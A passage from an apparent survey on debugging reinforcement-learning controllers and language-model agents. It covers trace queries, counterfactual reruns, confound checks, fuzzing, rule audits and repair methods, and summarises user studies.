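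The clip from this trace leaves out an abandoned lane change in frames 2 to 4, when the car moved to lane 2 and came straight back. Reading backwards to the nearest possible start cuts this off, though it may be the kind of dithering the user is looking for. Amitai and colleagues also set a maximum clip length, because long clips often matched the start and end but contained too much other behaviour. The limit makes the videos clearer, but it may exclude a car that takes several minutes to cross the highway. An engineer looking for slow or repetitive behaviour would want to raise the limit and play the seconds before each clip.

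### Whether lay people understand the queries

Amitai and colleagues tested the menus on 40 people recruited online and excluded two who finished far faster than the rest. After about ten minutes of training and some time to explore the tool, each participant answered six multiple-choice questions with four options each. Participants chose the query that could have produced a clip in two questions, the query that matched a written description in another two, and the description that matched a query in the last two.

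Participants scored significantly above the 25% expected from guessing on all six questions, and about 90% on four of them. They rated the tool as effective on most items but were neutral about its efficiency, and several wanted a simpler interface with fewer options.

Two mistakes accounted for about 90% of the wrong answers. Some participants mixed up "behind" and "in front of", and others didn't understand the constraints and mostly ignored them. The second mistake matters more for debugging, because without the constraint a query only sets conditions on two single frames and doesn't cover the middle of the clip.

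The study is good evidence that people without training in logic can recognise a correct query. Composing one is harder, since nobody offers the user four options, and the questions didn't test whether participants could turn a vague suspicion about the controller into a query of their own. (A separate study, in which graduate students used the tool to look for planted faults, comes closer to that.)

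### The attempts that a query leaves out

During the study with graduate students, one participant suspected a fault and set lane 1 as the end of the query, partly to see whether the controller would fail to get there. The experimenter had to explain that the clips could never show such a failure, because the tool returns only stretches that satisfy the query, and so every clip would end in lane 1.

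Some invented counts show how misleading this can be. Say the car leaves lane 1 on 200 occasions in the traces, clips can last up to ten seconds, and the outcomes after ten seconds (or at a crash, if that comes first) are as follows:

| Outcome | Occasions |
|---|---|
| Reached lane 4 | 120 |
| Went back to lane 1 | 50 |
| Still in lane 2 or 3 | 18 |
| Crashed | 12 |

A query that starts in lane 1 and ends in lane 4 finds the 120 successes. A user who watched them all could conclude that the controller crosses the highway reliably, when it did so only 60% of the time. Fixing the end at "crashed" has the opposite effect. All 12 clips show a lane change going wrong, and the user can't tell from them that 188 others didn't end in a crash.

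The user needs the share of attempts that ended in each way, so they have to define an attempt without referring to its result. This is fairly easy in the Frogger version because its predicates include the controller's actions. A stretch can start whenever the controller chooses "up", whatever happens to the frog afterwards. A program can then take a fixed-length window after each start and count the outcomes.

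Counting is necessary because watching a few clips isn't enough, even with the right query. ASQ-IT shows up to four randomly chosen clips at a time. If it drew four from all 200 occasions, the chance of seeing at least one of the 12 crashes would be about 22%.

A query for failures needs a deadline, such as "doesn't reach lane 4 within the next 100 frames". "Starts in lane 1 and never reaches lane 4" is a valid LTLf formula, but a single frame in lane 1 satisfies it, because the clip ends before the car can change lanes. The search described above would stop at that frame. The tool's search program accepts any LTLf formula, so it could handle a deadline, but participants had to ask for a way to exclude a lane because the menus didn't offer one.

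An empty result is also ambiguous. If no clip runs from lane 1 to lane 4, the controller may have tried and failed every time, never tried, or never been in lane 1. Searching again without the end condition separates the last case from the other two.

### Halting a run and looking inside

To go beyond the recorded traces, the user can halt a run, change something and let it continue.

Hammar and Stadler (2022), in *A System for Interactive Examination of Learned Security Policies*, let users halt a controller that defends a computer network and inspect its variables, as programmers do when debugging ordinary software. The controller receives statistics from an intrusion detection system and data on login attempts to the servers. It can take defensive actions, such as updating the firewall, and has to keep attackers out without disrupting service to ordinary clients.

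The user steps through a run in a web browser. One side of the screen shows the measurements the controller receives, its estimate of whether something is wrong and the probability that it will act. The other side shows the attacker's moves, which the controller can't observe directly. This let Hammar and Stadler see that a port scan, in which the attacker checks which services a machine offers, made the measurements spike and a defensive action very probable. A ping scan, which only checks which machines respond, didn't change the measurements, and the controller did nothing. Retraining wouldn't fix that as long as the controller receives only those measurements.

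They also found that if the attacker stays passive for a long time, the controller can mistake ordinary client traffic for an attack and take defensive action. A query about a single moment could easily miss this. The controller's input is its whole history of observations, so it may respond differently to the same traffic after a long quiet spell than after a short one.

The system as described lets the user halt and inspect a run but not edit it, so the user can't use it to establish that the quiet spell causes the false alarm. An engineer could test this by running the same client traffic after quiet spells of different lengths. Hammar and Stadler's paper is a demonstration and reports no user study.

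### Steering the run somewhere else

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that lets the controller act for a while, then halts it at a random moment. A second program steers to a part of the environment that the controller seldom visits. The controller then takes over again, and the user watches how it behaves there. Because the second program uses only permitted actions, it can't produce the impossible states that sliders can.

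The test used a grid with four rooms. The controller did well when it started in the room where it had trained but usually failed when it started in another. Participants watched ten videos of the controller, then saw the beginning of a run from the unfamiliar room and picked which of three continuations was real. Those who had watched the steered videos were right 36.38% of the time, barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing. Those who had watched ordinary runs were right only 4% of the time, and those who had watched the moments when the controller was most certain of its action were right 15% of the time. Each group had ten people.

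The answer options probably explain why people did so much worse than chance. One of the two wrong continuations always reached the goal, and people who had only watched the controller succeed would naturally choose it. The researchers noticed that many participants assumed a controller that does well in one situation does well everywhere. The steered videos seem to have corrected that assumption without giving people much idea of how the controller would fail. In a second task, where participants predicted only whether the controller would succeed or fail, scores ranged from 63% to 69%, with no significant difference between the groups.

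Steering was also easier here than it would usually be. The researchers wrote a program that could walk to any reachable cell of the grid. Writing one that can bring a car safely into every unusual traffic situation would be a serious project.

### Forcing a single action

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) presents COViz, a method that makes a much smaller change. At every step of a highway run, the program saves the simulator's state, forces the action with the second-highest Q-value and lets the controller drive on for seven steps. It then restores the saved state and continues the original run. The user watches both paths in one video, where a red rectangle splits off from the car to show where it would have gone.

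This produces a pair of paths for every step, far too many to watch. The program ranks them by

importance = |V(last state of the real path) − V(last state of the forced path)|

where V is the controller's own estimate of the future reward from a state, so the ranking can mislead in the same way as PolicyExplainer's list of states.

As with the box-carrying robot, a forced run can help check the controller's Q-values. It doesn't necessarily show whether the forced action was a good idea, because the controller's later actions may be the only reason the run goes badly.

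In other cases the forced action makes hardly any difference, because the controller undoes it. When the researchers selected states by the gap in Q-values between actions, the car usually returned to its original path right away, so the two paths were nearly identical. They suggest forcing a whole sequence of actions instead, and letting users choose the action when debugging. Letting users choose seems essential, because the action a user expected may well be the controller's third or fourth choice.

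In two studies, participants watched controllers trained with different rewards and judged which of two things each one prioritised, such as driving fast or changing lanes. In the first study, with 115 people, those who watched the paired paths were right 42% of the time, compared with 45% for those who instead saw bar charts splitting the expected reward by type and 64% for those who got both. The second study, with 49 people, had similar results. Amitai and colleagues describe even the 42% as better than random, which can be correct only if participants had more than two possible answers. The advantage of combining the paths and charts is clearer. The charts show the controller's expected reward, and the paths show what the car would have done.

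One forced run is weak evidence when the simulator includes random events. If a forced lane change ends in a crash, the engineer can restore the same moment and run it 20 times with the forced action and 20 times with the original one. If the forced action causes three crashes and the original causes one, the difference could easily be luck, but a difference of 15 to one is unlikely to be.

### Agents built from language models

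Developers also halt, edit and rerun agents in which a language model, a program that generates text, calls tools such as a web browser. Much of such an agent's state is its message history, which a person can read and rewrite. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) presents AGDebugger, a tool for teams of agents that exchange messages. It saves each agent's state before every message, so a developer can go back, edit a message and rerun the team from there. Eight participants had 30 minutes each to correct a failed run. All of them edited messages, usually to make an instruction more specific, but only two got the team to the right answer. The tool also restores earlier states only approximately. It can reopen a web page, but it can't restore everything behind the page or unsend an email. *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel,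 2026) adds breakpoints and a history of code changes for agents that write software. In a study of twelve people, the success rate for identifying bugs was 60% with AgentStepper and 17% with conventional tools. *DoVer* (2025) automates the edits and reruns, on the grounds that manual debugging is hard to scale.

AGDebugger's users were often unsure whether an edit had made any difference, with good reason. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the tasks from 536 failed runs without changing anything, with the model's randomness setting at zero. The same failure came back in only 68% of the repeats. When they replayed the recorded messages and tool results up to a chosen point and ran only the rest live, it came back in 81%, so about one run in five still turned out differently without any edit. Few of the changed outcomes were successes, though. Restarting the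 whole task fixed at most 6.9% of the failures within three attempts, while a single edit at the suspected point fixed 20%. To account for the remaining random variation, a developer can also rerun the original action from the restored point, as a placebo. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) attributes this kind of paired comparison to a method called ReplayRCA.

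## Deciding whether a mismatch is a fault in the controller

Rerunning the original action as a placebo keeps a developer from mistaking chance for the effect of an edit. Chance can also make a query's answer differ from what the user expected, as can several other things that aren't faults in the controller. Most of these take minutes to test, so the tests should come before changing the reward and retraining, which takes much longer and can introduce new faults.

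### Writing the expectation down

Before running a query, users should write down the number or range they expect and why. The prediction should be specific enough that the result could prove it wrong, such as "The car brakes in 10% to 25% of moments near a bus stop, as it does elsewhere, because a bus stop is no reason to brake." A prediction like "The car behaves sensibly near bus stops" is too vague to test.

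Researchers often explain a controller's behaviour without testing the explanation. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed published claims based on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a controller's output. It found 46 such claims in 11 papers. Forty offered an explanation of the controller's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some were impossible to refute, such as the claim that a controller had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

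Atrey and colleagues recommend stating each claim in a fixed form that gives the objects the map highlights, what the controller has therefore learned, and the resulting behaviour. A similar form for a query would give the variable, the action, the expected share, and how often the action should change when someone changes only that variable.

### Ruling out the other explanations

When the answer falls outside the expected range, the user can go through six explanations, roughly from the cheapest test to the most expensive.

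| Possible explanation | Test |
|---|---|
| Too few matching records | Look at the count and a 95% interval |
| The tool counted distinct cases, not moments | Count the rows in the plain record |
| The surrogate differs from the controller | Run the original controller on the same states |
| An unnamed variable moves with the named one | Split the records by the suspected variable, then change the named one alone in the controller's input |
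| The reward asks for the behaviour | Force the expected action from the same moments and compare the total reward |
| The expectation was wrong | See what a skilled person or another controller does in the same situation |

The interval alone can settle the question. If the light is green in three of five matching moments, the share is 60%, but the 95% interval (by Wilson's method, which suits small counts) is 23% to 88%, which is consistent with an expectation of 80%. With 300 green lights in 500 moments, the interval is 56% to 64%, which contradicts that expectation. Both intervals assume that the moments are independent, but a car that waits through 30 decisions produces 30 nearly identical records. If the 500 moments come from only four runs, the true uncertainty is much larger, so the tool should also display the number of runs.

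After the reward test, a behaviour may still be a fault but need a different repair. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write control programs for a simulated steel-rolling mill. The program with the highest reward exceeded the mill's force or torque limits 13 times in 81 test cases, compared with four times for a simple hand-written controller. The reward subtracts points for exceeding a limit but doesn't forbid it, so a program may earn more reward overall by exceeding one, in which case more training on the same reward wouldn't help.

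Checking the expectation is harder, because there may be no agreed right answer. Kang, You and colleagues (2026) faced a version of this problem in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, because some of their automatically generated test situations might be impossible for any controller. They counted a failure only if a second, independently trained controller succeeded in the same situation. This cautious rule leaves out faults that both controllers share, because it can't distinguish them from impossible tasks.

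### An example from start to finish

Suppose the inputs to a simulated car's controller include whether a bus stop is in view and whether a pedestrian is near the kerb. The car brakes in 16% of all recorded moments. An engineer writes down the expectation given above, that the car will brake in 10% to 25% of moments near bus stops, and then runs the query. The result is 50% near bus stops and 13% elsewhere.

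The 50% stands for 502 of 1,000 moments from 140 different runs, so the sample is large enough. The engineer counted them in the plain record of the original controller, which rules out the counting method and the surrogate. Next comes the search for an unnamed variable. People wait at bus stops, so the engineer splits the records by whether a pedestrian is near the kerb:

| Situation | Moments | Braking | Share |
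|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, bus stop | 600 | 480 | 80% |
| Pedestrian, no bus stop | 900 | 729 | 81% |
| No pedestrian, bus stop | 400 | 22 | 5.5% |
| No pedestrian, no bus stop | 8,100 | 405 | 5% |

The bus stop makes a difference of at most one point, with or without a pedestrian. It seemed to matter because a pedestrian is near the kerb in 60% of the moments with a bus stop and 10% of the moments without one.

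The split is good evidence, but the bus stop could still cause braking in some situations and prevent it in others, with the two effects cancelling out. So the engineer takes the 1,000 moments with a bus stop, changes only that variable to "no", and runs the original controller on both versions. The action is the same in all 1,000 pairs. Adding a bus stop to 1,000 moments without one doesn't change the action either. To check that the test can detect an effect, the engineer also removes the pedestrian from the 600 moments that have both a pedestrian and a bus stop, and the controller brakes in 31 of them instead of 480.

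The controller brakes for pedestrians, and the engineer had forgotten that people stand at bus stops, so the controller needs no repair. If the action had changed in 200 of the 1,000 pairs, the bus stop itself would have been affecting the controller's actions, and the engineer should have checked the reward next.

Changing the input works even if the record has no pedestrian variable to split by. Splitting can also mislead when the chosen variable is a result of the action, such as the car's speed one second later. If the car is slow a second later, it was usually braking, whatever the cause.

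Changing only one thing is difficult when the controller's input is an image. Painting out the bus shelter may also paint out the people in it. Atrey and colleagues call such a change a "fat-hand" intervention, because it alters something else that matters. They changed the game's state instead of the pixels, so the game rendered a consistent image.

In one test, Atrey and colleagues found that a controller for Amidar depended on the displayed score, which a designer would not want because a player doesn't need the score to choose a path. The maps often highlighted the score. When the researchers held it fixed, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers, the controller earned less reward, to varying degrees, usually because it died early. The maps looked much the same throughout, so they didn't show which changes would do harm.

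Records can sometimes refute a suspicion without such an experiment. The maps also seemed to highlight enemies more when the enemies were close to the player. Across 1,000 frames, however, the correlation between distance and highlighting was weak at best, and its direction varied between enemies. Moving the enemies then confirmed that distance had almost no effect.

### Links that the controller creates itself

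Two variables can move together in a controller's records because of the world, as when pedestrians gather at bus stops whatever the car does, or because of the controller's own habits. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call the second case policy confounding in *Bad Habits* and demonstrate it in a small maze. The controller sees a green or purple signal at the start, and later earns +1 for reaching the goal of that colour or −1 for reaching the other. It learns to take one path after green and another after purple. From then on, its location reveals which signal it saw, so it can ignore the signal.

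In Pearl's notation, with L for the location and R for the reward at the end:

R(L = green goal) = +1, but R(do(L = green goal)) = +1 or −1

In the records, the controller reaches the green goal only after a green signal, but someone may place it there after either signal.

No recorded run combines a green signal with the purple path, so splitting the records doesn't work here and someone has to create the missing cases. Suau and colleagues did this by adding a patch of ice that pushed the controller from one path to the other. Controllers trained with PPO, a common method that learns only from recent runs, could then no longer choose the right goal. Controllers that learned from a store of 100,000 past experiences still could, but their performance also dropped when the store held only 10,000.

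These mazes are deliberately simple, and Suau and colleagues leave open how common the problem is in realistic settings. *Breaking Habits* (2025) lists five studies that report evidence of it. An engineer can look for an empty row in the split table as a sign of the problem. If one combination of two variables never occurs, their effects can't be separated using the records, however many runs they contain.

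Programs that analyse records make the same mistake as people. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that works out the rules of a game from about 8,000 recorded steps. In Freeway, where cars cross the screen, the program identified a memory cell as the amount by which some cars move. The cell holds −1 throughout play, and those cars also move by −1. When the researchers changed the cell's value, the cars' speed stayed the same.

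### When every answer matches

In the bus-stop example, the engineer investigated because the answer was surprising. Suppose the variable is instead a sign warning of children, with the same counts. The engineer expects more braking near the sign, the query returns 50% against 13%, and nobody investigates further. But the sign has no effect on the controller, which brakes when children are visible and will pass a school at full speed when they are behind a parked van. The test that ruled out a fault at the bus stop would have revealed one here, so it is worth running on some answers that match expectations, especially where safety depends on the reason for an action.

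In the video game Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so the two are nearly always at the same height. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that controllers had learned to position their own paddle according to where the opponent's paddle was. A query about what the controller does when the ball is high would have returned the expected answer. A saliency map of the kind Dillies and colleagues show also looks right, because it highlights the ball and both paddles. But when the opponent's paddle was made invisible while it kept playing, a controller that had reached the maximum score failed to catch the ball.

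Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, ran tests like this on many more games. They made changes that should leave a game no harder, such as stopping all the cars in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross the road. To check this, they had more than 120 people play 15 of the changed games, and people's scores rose in 13. IMPALA, the controller that coped best, lost more than half its performance in 10.

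The researchers chose those 15 changes partly because most controllers did badly on them, so the comparison exaggerates how often controllers fail. Performance also fell over the wider set of about 30 changes, though IMPALA still averaged above the human expert level. A lower score shows that a controller depended on something in the original game, but not what that was. Stationary cars are also unfamiliar to a controller that has only seen moving ones. Finding the cause still requires running queries and changing one variable at a time.

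Language-model agents also pick up such cues. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), factual questions in the training data came with a pair of answer tags and usually needed a web search, while maths questions needed a tool that runs code. Adding the tags to a maths question led the agent to search the web instead. Average error can stay low because the misleading combination is rare, so the paper also measures error separately for each combination of correct answer and cue.

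### More questions than a person can ask

With 80 true-or-false variables, each variable in a state-to-action query can be true, false or open, which allows 3^80 queries, or about 10^38. Most of them would match no record. But even the queries that fix at most three variables number about 670,000:

80 × 2 + 3,160 × 4 + 82,160 × 8 = 670,080

Asking all the questions at one a minute, eight hours a day, would take about 1,400 working days. Someone who asks 50 in an afternoon has asked one in 13,000 of them.

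A program can run all of these queries, but someone has to review the results. If the program flags every condition under which an action's share differs from the base rate at the usual 5% significance level, it will flag about 33,500 conditions by chance even if no variable matters. Repeating the flagged queries on runs the engineer set aside beforehand would remove most of these false positives.

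Automatic testing can also look for failures directly. Fuzzing generates many starting situations, often by altering earlier ones, and runs the controller from each. Kang and colleagues compared five fuzzing methods with purely random testing on Mountain Car, a two-legged robot and a simulated car. From 1,000 random starts each, the controllers failed in 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2% of runs, respectively. At a rate of 1.1%, it takes about 270 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure, which would be tedious to do by hand but is easy to automate.

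MDPFuzz found the most failures, but SeqDivFuzz, which was designed to find varied failures, found more varied ones. Variety is more useful than number for debugging, because 500 crashes with one cause need only one repair. On simple tasks, random testing beat many of the purpose-built methods, though comparisons in the field often omit it. Once testing has found failures, a person can query the failed runs and compare how often each condition holds in them with how often it holds in all runs.

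### Rules for a program to check

Fuzzing detects only what somebody has defined as a failure. In the driving test, that meant a collision or not arriving within 200 steps, so a car that brakes at every bus stop passes if it still arrives in time. More detailed rules can catch more. Siboni and colleagues' controllers are readable programs, but they argue that "manual inspection does not scale" because each search produces dozens of programs and each program accepts a practically unlimited range of inputs. They therefore wrote 11 rules, for example that the mill must never roll a steel slab thinner than its target and should roll more slowly when the force is higher.

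The audit translates each program into logic and searches for an input that breaks a rule. If none exists, the rule holds for every input in the permitted range. Where the translation fails, the audit tries 207 test inputs. It checked 174 programs in a median of 0.05 seconds each and proved the three safety rules for all of them. It also showed that 92 programs never changed the rolling speed in response to force or temperature on the test inputs. The proofs don't apply to neural networks, but an engineer can run a network on test inputs and check, for instance, that adding a car to the east queue never turns an east-west green light red.

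The program with the highest reward passed all 11 rules without an error, then stalled on 5 of 42 jobs outside the usual range. In one, it had rolled a slab to 5.400015 mm and needed to reach 2 mm. The remaining reduction exceeded the mill's 3.4 mm limit by 0.000015 mm, so the condition for the program's finishing step was not met. Another part of the program then requested a reduction of 0.5 mm. The simulator treats any reduction under 1 mm as zero, so the slab's thickness did not change and the program repeated the request until time ran out. None of the rules required the slab to get thinner.

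The audit had faults too. Wrong test settings raised false alarms about 22 programs. An error in the translation also led to false proofs that 63 programs, including the best one, always give a thicker slab at least as large a reduction. The best program actually sets a reduction of 2.0 mm at a thickness of 7.00 mm and only 0.7 mm at 7.05 mm, and none of the 207 test inputs revealed this either. Siboni and colleagues corrected the errors and concluded that such tools need tests of their own. One such test is to plant a known violation and check whether the audit reports it.

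A person can notice behaviour that no rule forbids. Nobody had written a rule against watching the opponent's paddle in Pong, and nobody could list in advance everything a controller should ignore. Delfosse and colleagues found the habit by inspecting controllers they had built from readable concepts, such as the distance between two objects. Anyone watching the steel mill would wonder why the same slab kept going through unchanged. Once somebody has noticed the problem, it is easy to write a rule that the program must request a reduction of at least 1 mm whenever at least 1 mm remains and the mill allows a 1 mm reduction. Rechecking all 174 programs would take about ten seconds at the audit's usual speed.

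## Repairing the controller and checking the repair

A new rule in the steel-mill audit would flag the program that stalls, but someone would still have to fix the program. The fix may take one line in readable code, but an engineer repairing a neural network has to change the reward, the situations it trains in, or the examples it learns from. The right choice depends on the cause of the fault, but a query usually shows only the behaviour.

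### From the behaviour to the cause

*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark in which a language-model coding agent repairs controllers with planted faults. In one of its games, an agent moves around a grid with small treasures worth 1 point and large ones worth 10. Several of the faults have the same effect, making the agent settle for small treasures.

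For example, suppose a small treasure is one step away and a large one, with a reward of 10, is four steps away. With the intended discount factor of 0.99, the large treasure is worth 10 × 0.99³, or about 9.7, so the agent should go for it. If somebody set the discount factor to 0.3, the large treasure is worth only 10 × 0.3³ = 0.27. If the training program instead cuts every reward above 1 down to 1, the large treasure is worth 0.97. Either way, the agent takes the small treasure.

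A user can distinguish these two causes by setting the state by hand. When the large treasure is only two steps away, the agent with the wrong discount factor values it at 3 and takes it, while the agent with the cut rewards values it at 0.99 and still prefers the small one.

Once the engineer knows the cause, the choice of repair is usually clear:

| Cause | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The reward favours the wrong behaviour | Traffic lights switch back and forth, which lets more cars through per second but lengthens the queues | Change the reward and retrain |
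| Training left out some situations | Lights trained in off-peak traffic have to handle the rush hour | Add those situations and retrain |
| The input is wrong | A temperature sensor reads 5°C too high | Fix the sensor |
| The right behaviour is easier to show than to define | A robot arm carries coffee too close to a laptop | Give corrective examples |
| The fault occurs in a situation that a person can describe | A game character runs into enemies when there are coins above it | Patch or edit the controller for that situation |

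### Patching a game-playing agent

*Interactive Explanations* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) describes a system that lets people repair a bot in a clone of Super Mario Bros. The bot learned on the original game's first level, then failed at three points in a new level that the researchers designed with unfamiliar situations. It ran into enemies when there were coins above it. When it tried to jump on an enemy below a platform, it hit the platform and died. When it reached an enemy trapped between a pipe and a platform, it jumped in circles forever.

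A user who sees the bot run into an enemy pauses the game and moves a timeline back to the moment when it should have jumped. The user then selects "Why didn't" and "jump right", and gets a written answer after about five seconds. The program bases this answer on a comparison of the two actions' outcomes over the next two seconds of play. It also looks for a variable whose value would have to change for the bot to take the suggested action. For the enemy under the coins, the answer was that jumping right would make no progress and would be worse in the long run, but that the bot would jump if a certain nearby square held a pipe instead of air.

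The user enters the repair in the same sentence, which has drop-down menus for the relevant state variables, the action and the goal. For instance, the user can change the action to "jump right" and the goal to "kill an enemy". The program then sets up a small practice environment that fits the description, with killing an enemy as the only reward. The bot starts with the suggested action, then follows its old policy with some random actions mixed in. The share of random actions starts at 20% and rises by 5 percentage points after each failure. After three successes, the program computes a new policy from this experience and copies it into every state that matches the user's description. A patch takes about 5 to 30 seconds.

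Thirteen people with no expertise in reinforcement learning tried the system. Twelve got the bot through the level, and one couldn't fix the endless jumping. Fixing the three faults took 25 minutes on average. People spent 30 to 190 minutes with the system in total, partly on changes of their own, such as teaching the bot to attack enemies behind it. Eight of the 13 made all the changes they wanted.

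Arzate Cruz and Igarashi also tried to repair the bot the usual way, by adjusting the reward and retraining. They made eight new bots, and the policy search for each took three to seven hours. Two still had all three faults, and the other six still ran into enemies under coins. The researchers suspect that this fault came from wrong predictions of an action's outcome, which a different reward wouldn't correct.

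This is good evidence that patching can be much faster than retraining. It doesn't show how much the explanations helped, because nobody used the repair menus without them. The study reports no test of the patched bots on the original level, where a patch could do damage. The program suggests the two variables whose values come up most often in similar states. It doesn't compare those frequencies with a base rate, so it can suggest a variable as irrelevant as the fog in the braking example. If the user accepts such a variable, the program copies the patch into the wrong states. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi warn that patches with contradictory goals can produce new unwanted behaviour in similar states.

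### Corrective examples

People can also repair a controller by demonstrating the right behaviour, but more demonstrations don't necessarily help. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had 12 people guide a real robot arm as it carried a mug across a table. The mug had to stay upright, close to the table, and away from a laptop and from people. The robot already had a set of demonstrations that neglected one of these aims, and each participant added three more. The researchers then scored from 0 to 1 how well the robot's learned reward identified good movements.

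The result improved, by 0.021, only when the robot named the aim it was unsure about. It got slightly worse when the robot only asked for more demonstrations (by 0.018) and when participants first watched the robot carry out the task with the faulty reward (by 0.016). All participants knew the four aims from the start, so they seem to have needed help knowing which aim to focus on.

Part of the gain may have come from the learning program, which gave the named aim extra weight in the new demonstrations. The robot also always named the right aim in this study. In use, it would have to infer which aim to name from the demonstrations, for example by detecting that the distance to the laptop varies widely between them while the mug always stays upright. Merker and colleagues tested that step only in simulation.

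A robot can learn more from a single demonstration if the user also explains what it should ignore. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that has learned to fetch ceramic and metal mugs but crashes when asked to fetch a glass one. The user demonstrates the right movement once. The program then edits the robot's image of the scene, changing as little as possible, until the controller's actions match the demonstration. Here, it would find that the robot succeeds if the mug is ceramic, and show this to the user.

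The program then asks the user whether the material should matter. If the user says no, the program copies the demonstration with every material available to it and trains the controller further on the copies. If the user considers a glass mug a different kind of object, the program makes no copies.

Twenty people each worked on 12 failures in three simulated settings: a simple navigation task, rooms with keys and doors, and a robot arm moving objects on a table. They had to name the change since training that had caused each failure. In all three settings, they were significantly more accurate with the edited scenes than without them (p < 0.001). The improvement was largest for the robot arm, whose objects came in 29 shapes and 81 colours. Peng and colleagues report the accuracies only as charts. In an earlier pilot with the robot arm, none of five people could select the relevant features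 better than chance without such help.

In the procedure as described, participants answered once after seeing only the failure and again after seeing the edited scene, so some of the improvement may come from having a second try. The demonstrations also came from a program rather than from the users.

Peng and colleagues trained the controllers further on data that varied the correct feature as often as participants had named it, and a random feature the rest of the time. More accurate answers led to better controllers, though they again report the gain only in a chart.

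When the task depended on the changed feature, as in "go to the blue object", participants recognised this 79% of the time. In the other 21% of cases, the program would presumably have trained the robot to ignore a feature it needed.

### Editing a readable controller

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, replace the network instead of retraining it. They fit a decision tree to the network's actions and convert the tree into a short Python program of if-else tests. Each test uses one variable or the difference between two, such as the ball's height minus the paddle's. The Python program then plays the game, so an engineer who reads it is reading the controller itself, not a surrogate.

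In Seaquest, the manual tells players to rescue as many divers as they can, but the game gives no reward for bringing a diver to the surface. The controller therefore rarely did so. The researchers added one line at the top of the program, which makes the submarine go up when a variable for the first diver is above zero. The share of cases in which it saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. (This measure doesn't show how many divers it saved, which is what the manual asks for.)

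They also fixed the program's reliance on the opponent's paddle in Pong by replacing the opponent's height with the ball's in one of its six tests. The edited program played as well as before in the normal game and no longer did badly when the opponent stood still after returning the ball. Delfosse's group had earlier fixed the same problem by hiding the opponent and retraining.

Such edits are possible only if a readable program can do the task. With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat the networks on six of eight Atari games and came close on the other two, but they failed to control two of the four simulated robots. An edit also can't use a variable that the program doesn't receive. For example, if the input doesn't include the oxygen level in Seaquest, no added line can make the submarine surface when air runs short.

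The researchers made these edits themselves. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Munje and colleagues had ordinary users try editing a controller. Their 50 participants played a cooking game in which a person and an AI teammate prepare soups together, with four rounds in each of two kitchens. Ten of them could edit the teammate's decision tree between rounds by adding or removing tests and changing the actions. Three other groups of ten had a teammate with the same kind of tree but couldn't edit it. In the first of these groups, the teammate trained for five more minutes after each round. In the second, participants could only look at the tree, and in the third they didn't see it. The remaining ten participants played with a neural network.

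In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, people who could edit the tree scored significantly higher than the three groups that couldn't edit their trees. In the kitchen where cooperation was required, editing brought no significant advantage. Looking at the tree without being able to change it didn't raise scores in either kitchen.

The neural network did significantly better than every tree in the forced kitchen. In the optional kitchen, its lead over the edited trees wasn't significant, although it had started far ahead, averaging 295 points in training against the tree's 171. People who knew decision trees well improved more than others in that kitchen. Ratings of the editing screen averaged 58, with some above 75 and others below 35. The study shows that some people can improve a controller by editing it, but it didn't test whether they can repair a known fault, because Paleja and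 colleagues planted none for them to find.

### Repeating the queries

After any repair, the engineer should first repeat the query that exposed the fault. If the repair involved retraining, new traces alone can be misleading, because retraining changes both how the controller responds and which situations it encounters.

Suppose a controller kept the light red in 180 of 300 recorded moments with a lone car waiting on the east road. After the repair, the new traces contain only four such moments, and the car gets a green light in all of them. The repair may have fixed the fault, or the new controller may just leave the east-west light green whenever the crossing is empty, so that lone cars from the east rarely have to stop. The engineer can check by feeding the 300 old states to the new network. If it still keeps the light red in 150 of them, the repair has made the situation rarer but has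 hardly changed the response.

If the engineer added some of these states to the training data, the test should use the others, since the network may have learned the right action only for the states it was shown. States from the same run are often nearly identical, so it is better to set aside whole runs for the test.

Engineers can save the queries that gave the right answer before the repair and run them again after every change, as programmers do with regression tests. Each test would consist of a query, the states it uses and the expected range of answers. For example, a penalty for keeping a lone car waiting might teach the lights to interrupt a long queue for every single car. Engineers could detect this with a saved query that checks whether north-south traffic keeps its green light in at least 80% of states with ten cars queuing there and one car on the east road.

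Retraining also changes some answers by chance. The engineer can measure this variation by retraining the controller several times without the repair, just as rerunning an original action serves as a placebo. If the answer to a saved query varies between 78% and 88% across these versions, a drop from 85% to 80% after the repair is little evidence that the repair changed the answer.

An edit's effects are easier to limit when the controller is a readable program. The new line in Seaquest changes the action only in states where its condition holds, though it may also change how often the program reaches other states.

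### Comparing the old and new controllers

Saved queries cover only the questions someone thought to ask. To find other changes, the engineer can run the original and repaired controllers on the same states, taken from both controllers' traces, and look at where their actions differ. Say they differ in 2,500 of 50,000 states, and 300 of these are the lone-car states that the repair was meant to change. The other 2,200 are side effects, good or bad. The search that produces sentences about when a robot brakes can also describe these side effects, for instance as "the action changed when a car is waiting to turn left and the east road is empty". The engineer can then force each controller's action from the same moment, as in the test suggested for traffic-light Agents 1 and 2, to see which action leads to less waiting.

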